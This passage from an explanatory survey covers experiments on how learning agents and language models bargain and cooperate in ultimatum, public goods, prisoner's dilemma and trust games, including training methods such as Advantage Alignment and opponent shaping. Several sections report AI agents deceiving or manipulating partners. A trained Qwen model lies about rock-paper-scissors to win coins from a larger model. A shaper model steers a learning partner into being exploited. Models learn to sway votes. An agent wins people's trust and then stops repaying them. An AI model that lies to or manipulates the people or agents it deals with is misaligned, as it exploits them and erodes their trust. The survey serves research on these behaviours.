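In the game with a sum of 1 and offers of 0.5 or 0.1, the high offer is more profitable when over 44% of receivers are strict. In a hypothetical case, 35% of people are normally strict, but 55% are strict when they know they are training the proposer. A selfish agent that learns from people who know this will offer everybody 0.5. When it then meets ordinary customers, it earns 0.5 per offer, although offering 0.1 would earn an average of 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59. The refusals during training therefore get customers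 a higher offer and reduce the company's earnings.

How long this lasts depends on whether the agent keeps learning. If it occasionally tries an offer of 0.1, it will learn that 65% of customers accept, and it will lower its offers. People who took part in the training might delay this if they keep their habits from it, but other customers would not. A company that knew about the effect could also remove it by correcting the training data before customers used the agent.

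Training may not teach an agent to avoid unfair offers if people don't read how their responses will be used. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some participants could choose whether their data would train an AI and whether to read how. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the details. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read refused more unfair offers. A second experiment found that long explanations changed behaviour about as much as short ones.

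This fits poorly with the idea that refusing is a reflex, since merely hearing about the training did not trigger it. But the people who chose to read the details may have been stricter to begin with. If reading does make people stricter, whether the agent learns to offer more depends on how many people read. Suppose that 55% of readers and 35% of everyone else are strict. If a fifth of people read the details, 39% of people overall are strict, and a selfish agent still offers 0.1. Nearly half would have to read before it switched to 0.5.

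People can also use their influence over an AI for other purposes. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to write racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours.

It is uncertain how far the ultimatum game results apply to real bargaining. In the 2023 experiments, accepting an unfair offer could add at most 15 cents to a person's pay, and other research finds that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. Participants also never bargained with an AI that learned as they played. The researchers fixed the mix of offers in advance, so refusing one offer didn't change the next, and people couldn't see whether their teaching worked. With an agent that learned during the game, people might refuse more once they saw its offers rise, or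 give up if the offers stayed low, as many of the Q-learning receivers did.

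## Whether language models adjust when stakes and partners change

A Q-learning agent needs thousands of rounds to learn what a game rewards, but a language model is given the rules before its first move, so it could in principle adjust to new stakes or partners at once. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and xAI do this, using 3,950 games and giving the models no practice beforehand.

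### A shared target and a risk of losing everything

The game is a public goods game with a target, which researchers introduced in 2008 to study why groups fail to prevent dangerous climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player contributed. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose it all with probability p and keep it otherwise. Nobody gets their contributions back.

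An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 a round. If all six pay it, each ends with 20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each ends with 40 with probability 1 − p, which is worth 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better when

20 > 40(1 − p), that is, when p > 1/2.

A player who contributes nothing earns 36 on average when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. A player who contributes the fair share earns 20 at either risk.

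At high risk, a player's best choice depends on what the other five do. If they pay nothing, the player can add at most 40 units, which is too little for the group to succeed, so paying is pointless at any risk. If they pay 20 each, the sixth player decides whether the group succeeds, and paying 20 is better than paying nothing only when p is above one half.

Someone who dislikes risk might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 20 to a 90% chance of 40. To rule out risk aversion as an explanation, Huynh and colleagues also looked at payments that can't help the player who makes them. These are payments made when p is zero, or after the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it.

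### Nearly the same contribution at every risk

Each model first played in groups of six copies of itself, with ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0% to 100%. The table shows the average total a player paid. The last two columns cover all eleven levels. "Earnings lost" compares the model's average earnings with the most a group could have earned on average.

| Model | Paid at 0% risk | Paid at 10% | Paid at 90% | Groups reaching target | Earnings lost |
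|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

Four models paid about the fair share at 10% risk, which cost them 16 of the 36 units they could have earned. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk, so it responded to whether there was a risk but not to its size. When people played by the same rules in 2008, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

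Qwen's groups failed because 95% of players paid nothing in the last round, after paying 2 units in each of the first nine, which usually left the pool at 108. Suppose a player has 22 units left and the other five are about to pay their last 2. Paying leaves the player with 20. Not paying leaves 22, but with a probability p of losing them all, so the player keeps 19.8 on average when p is 10% and 2.2 when p is 90%. Not paying therefore lowers the player's average payoff by only 0.2 units at the lower risk and by 17.8 at the higher one, yet Qwen skipped the payment about as often in both cases.

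Grok's groups, by contrast, overpaid. They reached the target of 120 units in about the seventh round, and each player then paid in another 13. Grok and Gemini would score the same on a test that recorded only whether groups reached the target, although Grok's players earned 5 units on average and Gemini's earned 20.

### What changes when the prompt states a goal

The basic prompt doesn't tell the players what to aim for, but it says that the group "must" reach the target and calls the loss a "disaster". Huynh and colleagues replaced these phrases with neutral ones, and most models still paid when the risk was zero. They then added an opening that included the sentence "The only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff." The average payments in that version were as follows.

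| Model | Paid at 0% risk | Paid at 10% | Paid at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal eliminated most of the pointless payments at zero risk, except Grok's. With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. At 10% risk, its players earned about 29 units on average, less than the 36 they would have earned by paying nothing but more than the 20 they had earned before the goal was stated.

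Misreading the rules doesn't explain why the models' payments barely changed with risk. In separate calls during the game, the team asked one player in each group whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target earns more on average than paying nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. All three changed their answer as the risk rose. Yet the players who gave these answers paid an average of 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. These games used the basic prompt, without a stated goal.

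At 10% risk, a player who wants the highest average payoff should start by paying nothing, whether the others pay their share or nothing. If the others pay their share, paying nothing earns 36 on average and paying 20 earns 20. If the others pay nothing, the figures are 36 and 18. These figures address a possible objection to the question, that it compares two outcomes for the whole group, which no single player can choose.

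### Why playing with copies proves little

When every player is a copy of the same agent, different rules can produce the same play. At 90% risk, an agent that works out its best response to partners who pay 2 a round will also pay 2, just like an agent that always pays 2. Changing the risk distinguishes these two agents, but it doesn't show whether an agent responds to its partners, because copies rarely do anything unusual.

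Suppose one agent always contributes 10 tokens, and another contributes 5 plus half of what the others gave on average in the previous round. If six copies of the second agent play together and all start at 10, they will keep contributing 10, as six copies of the first would. With partners who give nothing, the second agent drops to 5 while the first stays at 10.

The models may also have had little to respond to in Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, where groups of copies of Qwen 2.5 models, an older family, played a ten-round public goods game. Their contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, which Teo calls static play. In Teo's human comparison data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round out of 20. But the largest model did respond when Teo told it the others' average contribution. It gave between 0.47 and 0.70 of a token more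 for each one-token increase in that average, much like people who cooperate conditionally.

### Partners who behave differently

Huynh and colleagues therefore had one model play with five scripted players. When the scripted players always paid 0, the target was impossible to reach, and when they always paid 4, they reached it without the model's help. In both cases the model should pay nothing. When they always paid 2, the model should pay nothing if the risk was below 50% and 20 if the risk was above 50%. The table shows the models' total payments, averaged over five risk levels from 10% to 90%.

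| Model | Partners pay 0 | Partners pay 2 | Partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

The models contributed something in every one of the 1,000 scripted games. They played perfectly in 186 games, and in each of those games the right total happened to be 20.

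This is a harsh standard, because the models didn't know that their partners were scripts and may have needed a few rounds to find out. But in most games, the outcome could no longer change after round six. From then on, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna paid almost nothing. With partners who never paid, Qwen paid another 12 units and Grok another 11. With partners who always paid 4, Qwen paid another 8 and Grok another 16.

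"Without adaptation" fairly describes how most of these models treat risk, but it is too sweeping for how they treat partners. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what the model paid. Risk, including any effect it had only with certain partners, explained at most 5%, compared with half for a player who always chose the best response.

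GPT-5.6 Luna also took advantage of other models. It paid an average of 10.5 units when playing with five Grok players and 19.1 when playing with five copies of some other model. The Q-learning agents described earlier similarly exploited partners who demanded nothing, but only after long training.

In mixed groups, contributing exactly a fair share also proved fragile. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but only 11 of 30 groups did when a Qwen player replaced one of the six Gemini players. Groups of five Claude players and one Qwen player always succeeded, because Claude tends to contribute slightly more than its share.

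### Which model would spread

Even if models don't adapt, their users can switch to different ones. Huynh and colleagues asked which of the five models would spread if agents copied whichever earned more. They put the average earnings from the mixed groups into the imitation formula with β = 1, assumed that new models appear rarely, and calculated the share of time each model would make up the whole population.

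In a population of six agents that all play in one group, Qwen does best, dominating the population 89% of the time at 10% risk, 66% at 50% and 47% at 90%. At 90% risk, the resulting groups reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, Qwen still does best at 10% risk, but Gemini dominates almost all the time at 50% and 90%.

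The small population favours Qwen because members of a group share the same pool and the same lottery, so whoever pays less earns more than the others, whatever happens to the group. At 90% risk, one Qwen player beside five Gemini players earned 9.5 on average, and the Gemini players earned 9.2. In a group of six Gemini players, each would have earned 20. Qwen lowers its own earnings but lowers the others' slightly more, so it is ahead when agents compare themselves only with their own group.

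If one Qwen agent joins 29 Gemini agents, it is in a spoiled group every time and still earns 9.5. Each Gemini agent meets it in 5 games out of 29 and earns 20 in the rest, for an average of 18.1. With a gap that large, a Gemini agent would copy the Qwen agent about once in 5,500 comparisons. Even in a population of seven, Gemini agents would earn 11.0 against Qwen's 9.5, because each is outside the spoiled group in one game out of six.

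Gemini can also enter a population of Qwen agents. Nearly all groups there miss the target anyway, so a lone Gemini agent earns 2.0 while the Qwen agents earn about 2.2. Gemini can easily spread by chance despite such a small disadvantage, and once there are enough Gemini agents to fill whole groups, those groups earn 20 each. At 10% risk, missing the target costs too little for Gemini to gain an advantage this way, so the model that pays less wins in both populations.

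The researchers found that removing one of the available models could change the winner. The winner also depends on β, which is high here for a game with up to 40 units at stake. With β = 0.1, no model holds the six-agent population more than about a third of the time.

### Offers that change with the sum and the receiver

In the ultimatum game, language models seem to respond to stakes. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models how they would split $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 in a single round. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and the receiver was either a person or another AI. The researchers also asked each model for the smallest share a receiver should accept. The two middle columns give changes in percentage points.

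| Model | Average offer | Change when the sum is ten times larger | Change when the receiver is a person | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0 | +7 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23% | +6 | −24 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33% | −5 | +27 | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44% | −9 | −2 | 10% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62% | −5 | +7 | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 68% | −13 | +13 | 36% |

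Offers differed sharply between situations, which the averages don't show. According to the fitted figures, when playing for itself, DeepSeek offered another AI 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000, while it offered people half of any sum. The larger Llama offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person.

Offers above half are easier to understand when a model plays for itself, since the prompt gives it no reason to keep the money. But the smaller Llama also advised people to offer other people more than 80% of $10, which is bad advice for anyone trying to earn money, because receivers almost always accept half. Many of the models' written explanations described refusal as the main risk. In one, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9. Araujo and Uhlig caution that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at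 its offer. They suspect that training models to be helpful and polite causes the generosity, but they didn't test this.

They also estimated how much money the proposers gave up. For human receivers, they assumed that people accept every offer of 25% or more and reject every lower one. For AI receivers, they used the same model's stated minimum for accepting an offer. When the models played for themselves against another AI, GPT-5 mini gave up 8% of the best possible payoff, Mistral 11% and the larger Llama 96%. Against people, they gave up 60%, 65% and 97%.

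These losses come from opposite mistakes. GPT-5 mini usually offered people less than 25%, and the larger Llama gave nearly everything away. The sharp cut-off exaggerates how much proposers lose by making low offers, because under it a 10% offer to a person earns nothing. Among the American students in CORE Econ's table, a 10% offer earned the proposer 54% of the sum on average, and the best offer earned 60%. GPT-5 mini might therefore have done much better against those students than the estimate suggests.

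### Stakes that should make no difference

A proposer who cares only about money, and expects the same of the receiver, should offer the same percentage whatever the size of the sum. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested the same idea more strictly. Pairs of models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which each tried to keep its penalties low, and the researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Like switching from dollars to cents, this doesn't change which choice is better.

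Cooperation still changed with the factor. Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27% and 91% of the time, GPT-5.4 Nano between 44% and 68%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite between 68% and 87%. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B varied by less than 10 percentage points. Cooperation shifted most at small factors, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were reacting to the small amounts or to how decimals look in a prompt.

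Four of these models also played the collective-risk game, where most of them hardly reacted when the risk rose from 10% to 90%, even though this reverses which choice is better for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, they did react to a change of units, which doesn't affect which choice is better. Both results make sense if the models respond more to how a prompt looks than to what the payoffs imply. But it is then hard to say that a model has a fixed level of cooperation, because the level measured in one version of one game may not hold in others.

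The effects of instructions can be just as unpredictable. Han and colleagues told each player that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. At every payoff scale, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish. Perhaps they didn't associate the neutral labels "Option A" and "Option B" with cooperation as the researchers intended.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning at length before answering may not make a model respond better to incentives to cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, they could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other, or one without this option. Llama 3.3, which doesn't reason at length, contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini,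 an early reasoning model, contributed an average of 5.4, and its contributions eventually fell to zero.

In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff where nobody could punish it. This is correct for a selfish player, since in a group of seven each contributed token returns only 0.23 to the player who gave it. But the o1-mini players earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 46.8 for the Llama players, so each o1-mini player did worse by reasoning this way among copies of itself.

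The results for o3-mini, another reasoning model, don't fit a simple link between reasoning and free-riding. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high setting only once. At low and medium, it mostly kept to a fixed contribution of around 10 tokens. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

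Findings also differ on the last round. The Qwen 2.5 models kept contributing in a round that Teo had labelled as the last, while other researchers have found that more capable models defect there. Teo suggests that larger models may be able to reason backwards from the end of a game. Defecting at the end may also be a habit, because Qwen3-235B stopped paying in the last round of the collective-risk game even when the payment would have saved most of its earnings.

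### How fixed is the default?

Huynh and colleagues use "default" for contributions that barely change with risk under a given prompt. The strongest argument against reading this as a failure to adapt is that the prompt itself may suggest how much to contribute. It mentions "an average of 2 per player per round" and gives the example of someone who contributes 2 every round. Given this text and a group target of 120, a model may contribute 2 because it interprets that as the task.

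Deleting the two hints didn't significantly lower any model's payments, and Qwen and Grok paid much more without them, so the hints alone didn't cause the contributions. However, the researchers kept the hints in the version that stated a goal, so they never tested a clear goal without a suggested answer. They also tested only a selfish goal, in one wording. Claude and Gemini may have stopped paying at zero risk because they were given a goal at all, or because that goal was selfish.

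Fear of losing everything could explain more of why the models' payments barely changed with the level of risk. Once the prompt stated the goal, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk and about 20 at both 10% and 90%. A person whose satisfaction grew with the logarithm of their money would do the same, because they would find any chance of ending with nothing unacceptable. They could still say, correctly, that paying nothing earns more on average.

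Continuing to pay can also make sense once a game is under way. At 30% risk, a player who has paid 2 units in each of six rounds has 28 left. If everyone else keeps paying, the player is certain to finish with 20 by continuing, but would finish with an average of 19.6 (0.7 × 28) by stopping. The mistake at that risk is to start paying, and a total over ten rounds doesn't show when it happened.

The team tested one model per company, of the kind that might be used to run many agents at once. The versions of Qwen and Grok it used don't reason before they answer, and these two models wasted the most. The prompt also didn't show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some payments into a full pool.

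None of this explains why Qwen withheld 2 units at 90% risk, when contributing them would have saved about 18. The evidence on Claude and Gemini supports a narrower claim, that they pay the same at 10% and 90% risk even when told that only their own money matters. This may be extreme caution. GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted to its partners under the basic prompt, and to the size of the risk once the prompt stated a goal, so "fixed default" is a poor description of its behavior.

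The models also had no chance to learn from their results. Each game began with the same instructions and no memory of earlier games, even after a model's groups had failed nine times.

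## Language models trained on their own payoffs

Developers can use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model's parameters after each batch of games, so that it learns from the results. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

### Three games where taking more always pays

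The models played three games, each with two players and ten rounds. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. The prompt called the actions A and B and didn't name the game, so that the models couldn't simply rely on text about it in their training data.

In the item game (Split No-Comm), the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to a player. Both players know all the values and make their requests at the same time. If they ask for more of an item than there is, each gets a share in proportion to their request.

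The coin game (Trust-and-Split) applies the same division rule to ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the better rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point to the other. Players see only their own hand, so they have to exchange messages to find out who values the coins more. Both hands become public after the round, which exposes any lies.

Nobody can refuse a deal in these games, and in a single round a player always does best by asking for everything. If both players ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other. If the player who values the coins less asks for none, the other gets 100. That player's greed therefore earns them 5 points and loses their partner 50. The roles change from round to round, so two greedy players average 27.5 points each per round, while two who leave the coins to whoever values them more average 50.

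### Training on individual reward

Each model trained against copies of itself, with each player rewarded only for its own points. All the models became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their average score fell from more than 1 point a round to 1, the payoff for mutual defection. In the other two games, Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before they began asking for everything, while Llama and Gemma models became greedy right away. In the coin game, the players told each other their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, since their partners asked for everything anyway.

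The models learned to defect because defecting always earns more in the current round. Cooperating earns more overall only if the partner retaliates against defection later in the same game, and the untrained models evidently didn't retaliate enough. The training algorithm also treats the partner as fixed, even though the partner is learning too. The partner was a copy of the same model, so an update that taught one player to take more taught the other to do the same, and both ended up with less. Some Q-learning agents escape mutual defection, but none of these language models did.

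### Taking the partner's response into account

Opponent shaping means acting to influence what another agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea. The paper's agents calculated how their own behaviour would affect their partner's next learning step, and two such agents learned tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where ordinary learners defected. The computation this takes grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

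Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment, which some of them had helped develop for small neural networks. A player's advantage in a round is how much more it earns from that round onwards than it does on average in other plays of the same game, with later earnings counting for less. Ordinary training makes a choice more likely when the player's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment uses this number instead:

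credit in round t = Aₜ + λ × δ × Bₜ × (δAₜ₋₁ + δ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Aₜ is the agent's own advantage in round t, and Bₜ is its partner's. The bracket is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent ones counting more. The discount factor δ was 0.9 or 0.96, depending on the game. λ (β in the paper) controls the strength of the added term, and setting λ to zero gives ordinary training.

Suppose λ is 0.5, δ is 0.9, and the agent did 2 points worse than usual in the previous round because its partner defected. The agent now defects, which gives it an advantage of 0.5 and its partner an advantage of −3. The added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × (0.9 × −2) = 2.43, so the credit is 2.93 and the agent becomes more likely to retaliate in such situations. If the agent had done 2 points better than usual in the previous round, the added term would be −2.43 and the credit −1.93. The agent would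 then become less likely to defect against a partner who had treated it well.

The method assumes that the partner tends to choose the action that is worth more to it, so an agent that helps after good rounds and harms after bad ones gives the partner a reason to treat it well. But λ can't be too large, because an agent can also increase the added term by doing badly when its partner does badly. The term is then the product of two negative numbers, which is positive. Piche and colleagues saw agents do this.

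The table shows average points per player per round when agents play with copies of themselves. The best possible averages for the item and coin games follow from the rules.

| Game | Both greedy | Trained with the added term | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Items | 82.5 | 109.8 | 127.5 |
| Coins | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 |

The averages for items and coins combine successful and failed training runs. In each game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 119 points with items and 46 with coins. The method may also depend on the model. All of these results come from one Qwen 2.5 model, and when the team tried Olmo 3 in the coin game, all three runs broke down into malformed text. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the original small-network version of Advantage Alignment out of a tournament in *Discovering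 Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* because it had failed their reproduction tests.

### Whether the trained agents can be exploited

An agent that always cooperates would also do well with copies of itself, but others could take advantage of it. To test this in the coin game, Piche and colleagues trained some agents on the two players' combined points. The next table gives each agent's average points per round, followed by its partner's.

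| Agent trained on | With a greedy partner | With a partner trained on combined points |
|---|---|---|
| Its own points | 27.5 and 27.5 | 50.6 and 17.5 |
| Combined points | 17.5 and 50.6 | 49.9 and 49.9 |
| Its own points, with the added term | 26.2 and 30.0 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Agents trained on combined points scored almost perfectly with each other and very badly with greedy partners. Agents trained with the added term lost little to greedy partners because they soon stopped giving way. With cooperative partners, they earned 44.9 points to the partners' 37.1. They may have exploited these partners slightly, or the two failed runs may explain the gap. If those runs behaved like the greedy agents in the table, the other six earned about 43 points and so did their partners. In the item game, the same calculation still leaves the agents ahead of unconditional cooperators, with about 131 points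 to 114.

An agent faces a harder test when its partner trains specifically to beat it. Piche and colleagues first trained a Qwen model, rewarding it only for its own points, to play the coin game against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose parameters stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, but it was running at its lowest reasoning setting and might have noticed the lie with more reasoning. Against a fixed agent trained with the added term, a new learner couldn't gain an advantage and learned to cooperate.

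In that last test, the agent with the added term no longer learned. It followed a state-dependent rule, much like tit-for-tat, and this was enough for its partner to learn to cooperate. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't produce reliable cooperation in the item and coin games.

### Steering a partner that is still learning

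In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one language model, called the shaper, to influence another model while that model was learning. Both were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and each chose its actions by producing a single letter. The shaper's partner was an ordinary learner that updated its parameters after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after every five games, and its training rewarded it for its total payoff across all five.

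The shaper couldn't see its partner's parameters. Its prompt gave the last round's choices and a running count of how often each combination of choices had occurred over the five games. From these it could learn that its choices in early games changed how its partner played in later ones. Similar counts within each game didn't help an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma.

The table shows average points per round after training. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses one if they don't. In chicken, each player wants to drive straight while the other swerves, but both lose heavily if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, both do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing.

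| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 points, so the shaper earned almost the maximum. During training, it first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while so that the partner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. It succeeded equally well with partners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

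The partner ended up earning only 0.10 points a round, although it was trained on its own payoff and could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. It had probably stopped trying defection, because a language model rarely produces an answer to which it gives a very low probability. A partner that kept experimenting should be harder to exploit this badly.

### How the goal changes the result

In the stag hunt, the shaper's payoff was highest when both players did well. In the last game in the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues created a similar incentive by raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. They left the partner's payoffs the same, so the partner could still gain in any single round by defecting, but it learned to cooperate.

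Rewarding the shaper for the two players' combined points did not have this effect. The shaper ended up cooperating while its partner defected, which shows that rewarding an agent for the total can make it easy to exploit. When the partner defects, the total is 4 if the shaper cooperates and 2 if it also defects, so the shaper has no reason to retaliate. With the bonus, the shaper gets 0 by cooperating with a defector and 1 by defecting, so it does have a reason.

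The method of Lee and colleagues, which uses small neural networks instead of language models, produced both exploitation and mutual cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained with this method, called a shaper, cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds with an ordinary learner, which ended up cooperating in 92.9%. Two copies of the shaper cooperated with each other in 99.8% of their final rounds. These results match the shaper's training goals, which were to maximize its own payoff when it trained with an ordinary learner and the average of both players' payoffs when it trained with a copy of itself.

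The behavior of trained language models has also depended on their goal in games with more conversation. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes models that play *Avalon* and other games where players hide their roles. The models learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured that effect.

Selfish goals may lead to cooperation when both sides can shape each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on their own payoffs in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, and had to work out from the play which kind of partner it faced. The models learned to adapt within a game, which left them open to extortion, where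 a partner pushes them into cooperating on unfair terms. When two models tried to extort each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The models defected when they didn't have the varied partners or were told whom they faced.

This suggests that training with varied partners might replace the added term in Advantage Alignment. When Piche and colleagues removed the term but let their models train with earlier versions of themselves, the models still became greedy in every run. Earlier versions of one model may not differ enough for it to learn to adapt.

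### Offers to a partner that learns

None of these studies used the ultimatum game, but its payoffs show how a shaper could set a norm. Suppose the proposer can offer either 0.5 or 0.1 out of a sum of 1. A receiver that learns only from its own earnings will learn to accept 0.1 if the proposer never offers more, because it otherwise gets nothing. A proposer that learns in the same way will learn to offer 0.5 if the receiver never accepts less. If only one side can shape the other, that side's goal largely determines which norm they reach.

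If both players can hold out, the receiver has an advantage. With each refusal, the receiver loses the 0.1 it could have accepted, and the proposer loses the 0.5 it would have kept by offering half. Whichever player outlasts the other gains 0.4 in every later round. The receiver therefore makes up for four refusals in one round at the high offer, while the proposer would need five rounds at the low offer. As with the Q-learning agents, holding out works only if the same two players keep meeting.

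Training the proposer on combined earnings wouldn't make it fair either. Every accepted deal adds up to 1, however unequal, so the proposer would be rewarded only for avoiding refusals. To teach receivers to expect half, its goal has to include how the sum is divided, and it has to treat strict receivers better than lenient ones. The Discriminatory proposers of Song and colleagues follow a fixed rule that treats strict receivers better.

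### People as the partners

Neither Piche and colleagues nor Garcia Segura and colleagues tested their agents with people. The closest work on language models may be *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), which used a bargaining game whose rewards could range from cooperative to competitive. The researchers also collected data from people, but the models trained by self-play, so they weren't learning how to influence what people learn. Self-play made the models' conversations less varied and didn't seem to teach them negotiation tactics.

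*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) offers older evidence that a trained agent can steer people. It used a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some of them to the agent. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the agent chose how much of it to return. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how people would invest, then used its predictions to train two agents, one to earn as much as possible and the other to equalize the two players' total earnings.

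The selfish agent repaid a lot in the early rounds to win people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It played with 209 people and earned more than the fair agent, which played with 155. The fair agent produced a smaller earnings gap. It also won people's trust with high early repayments, because it couldn't equalize earnings with someone who invested little. A person who sends 4 of their 20 units keeps 16 while the agent receives 12, so the person stays ahead even if the agent returns nothing. If they send 10, the agent receives 30 and can return 10, leaving both with 20.

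Each person played only one short game, so this doesn't show whether an agent can teach people a norm that they carry into later interactions. People may also resist if they notice that an agent is shaping their behavior. Treiman and colleagues found that people refused more unfair offers when they believed an AI was learning from them, but nobody has paired people who believe this with an agent trained to shape their behavior.

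The language-model experiments all had two players, so larger groups are another gap. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the Advantage Alignment formula to larger groups by summing the extra term over all the other players. The formula would be hard to use with people because it needs every partner's advantage during training, so a company would have to estimate what each deal is worth to each customer.

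## Societies of language models that copy, gossip and set rules

Language-model agents can change each other's behaviour without retraining, by reading about each other's results, passing on advice, spreading gossip or voting on rules. Researchers have tested whether groups of agents reach a cooperative norm in these ways.

### The donor game of 2024

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 copies of one model play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form random pairs, the donor gives up as many units as it likes, and the recipient gets twice that number. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. But donors see how much the recipient gave in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner in that round gave in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

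After the game, the six richest agents stay. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, then all twelve play again. The experiment runs for ten generations in all.

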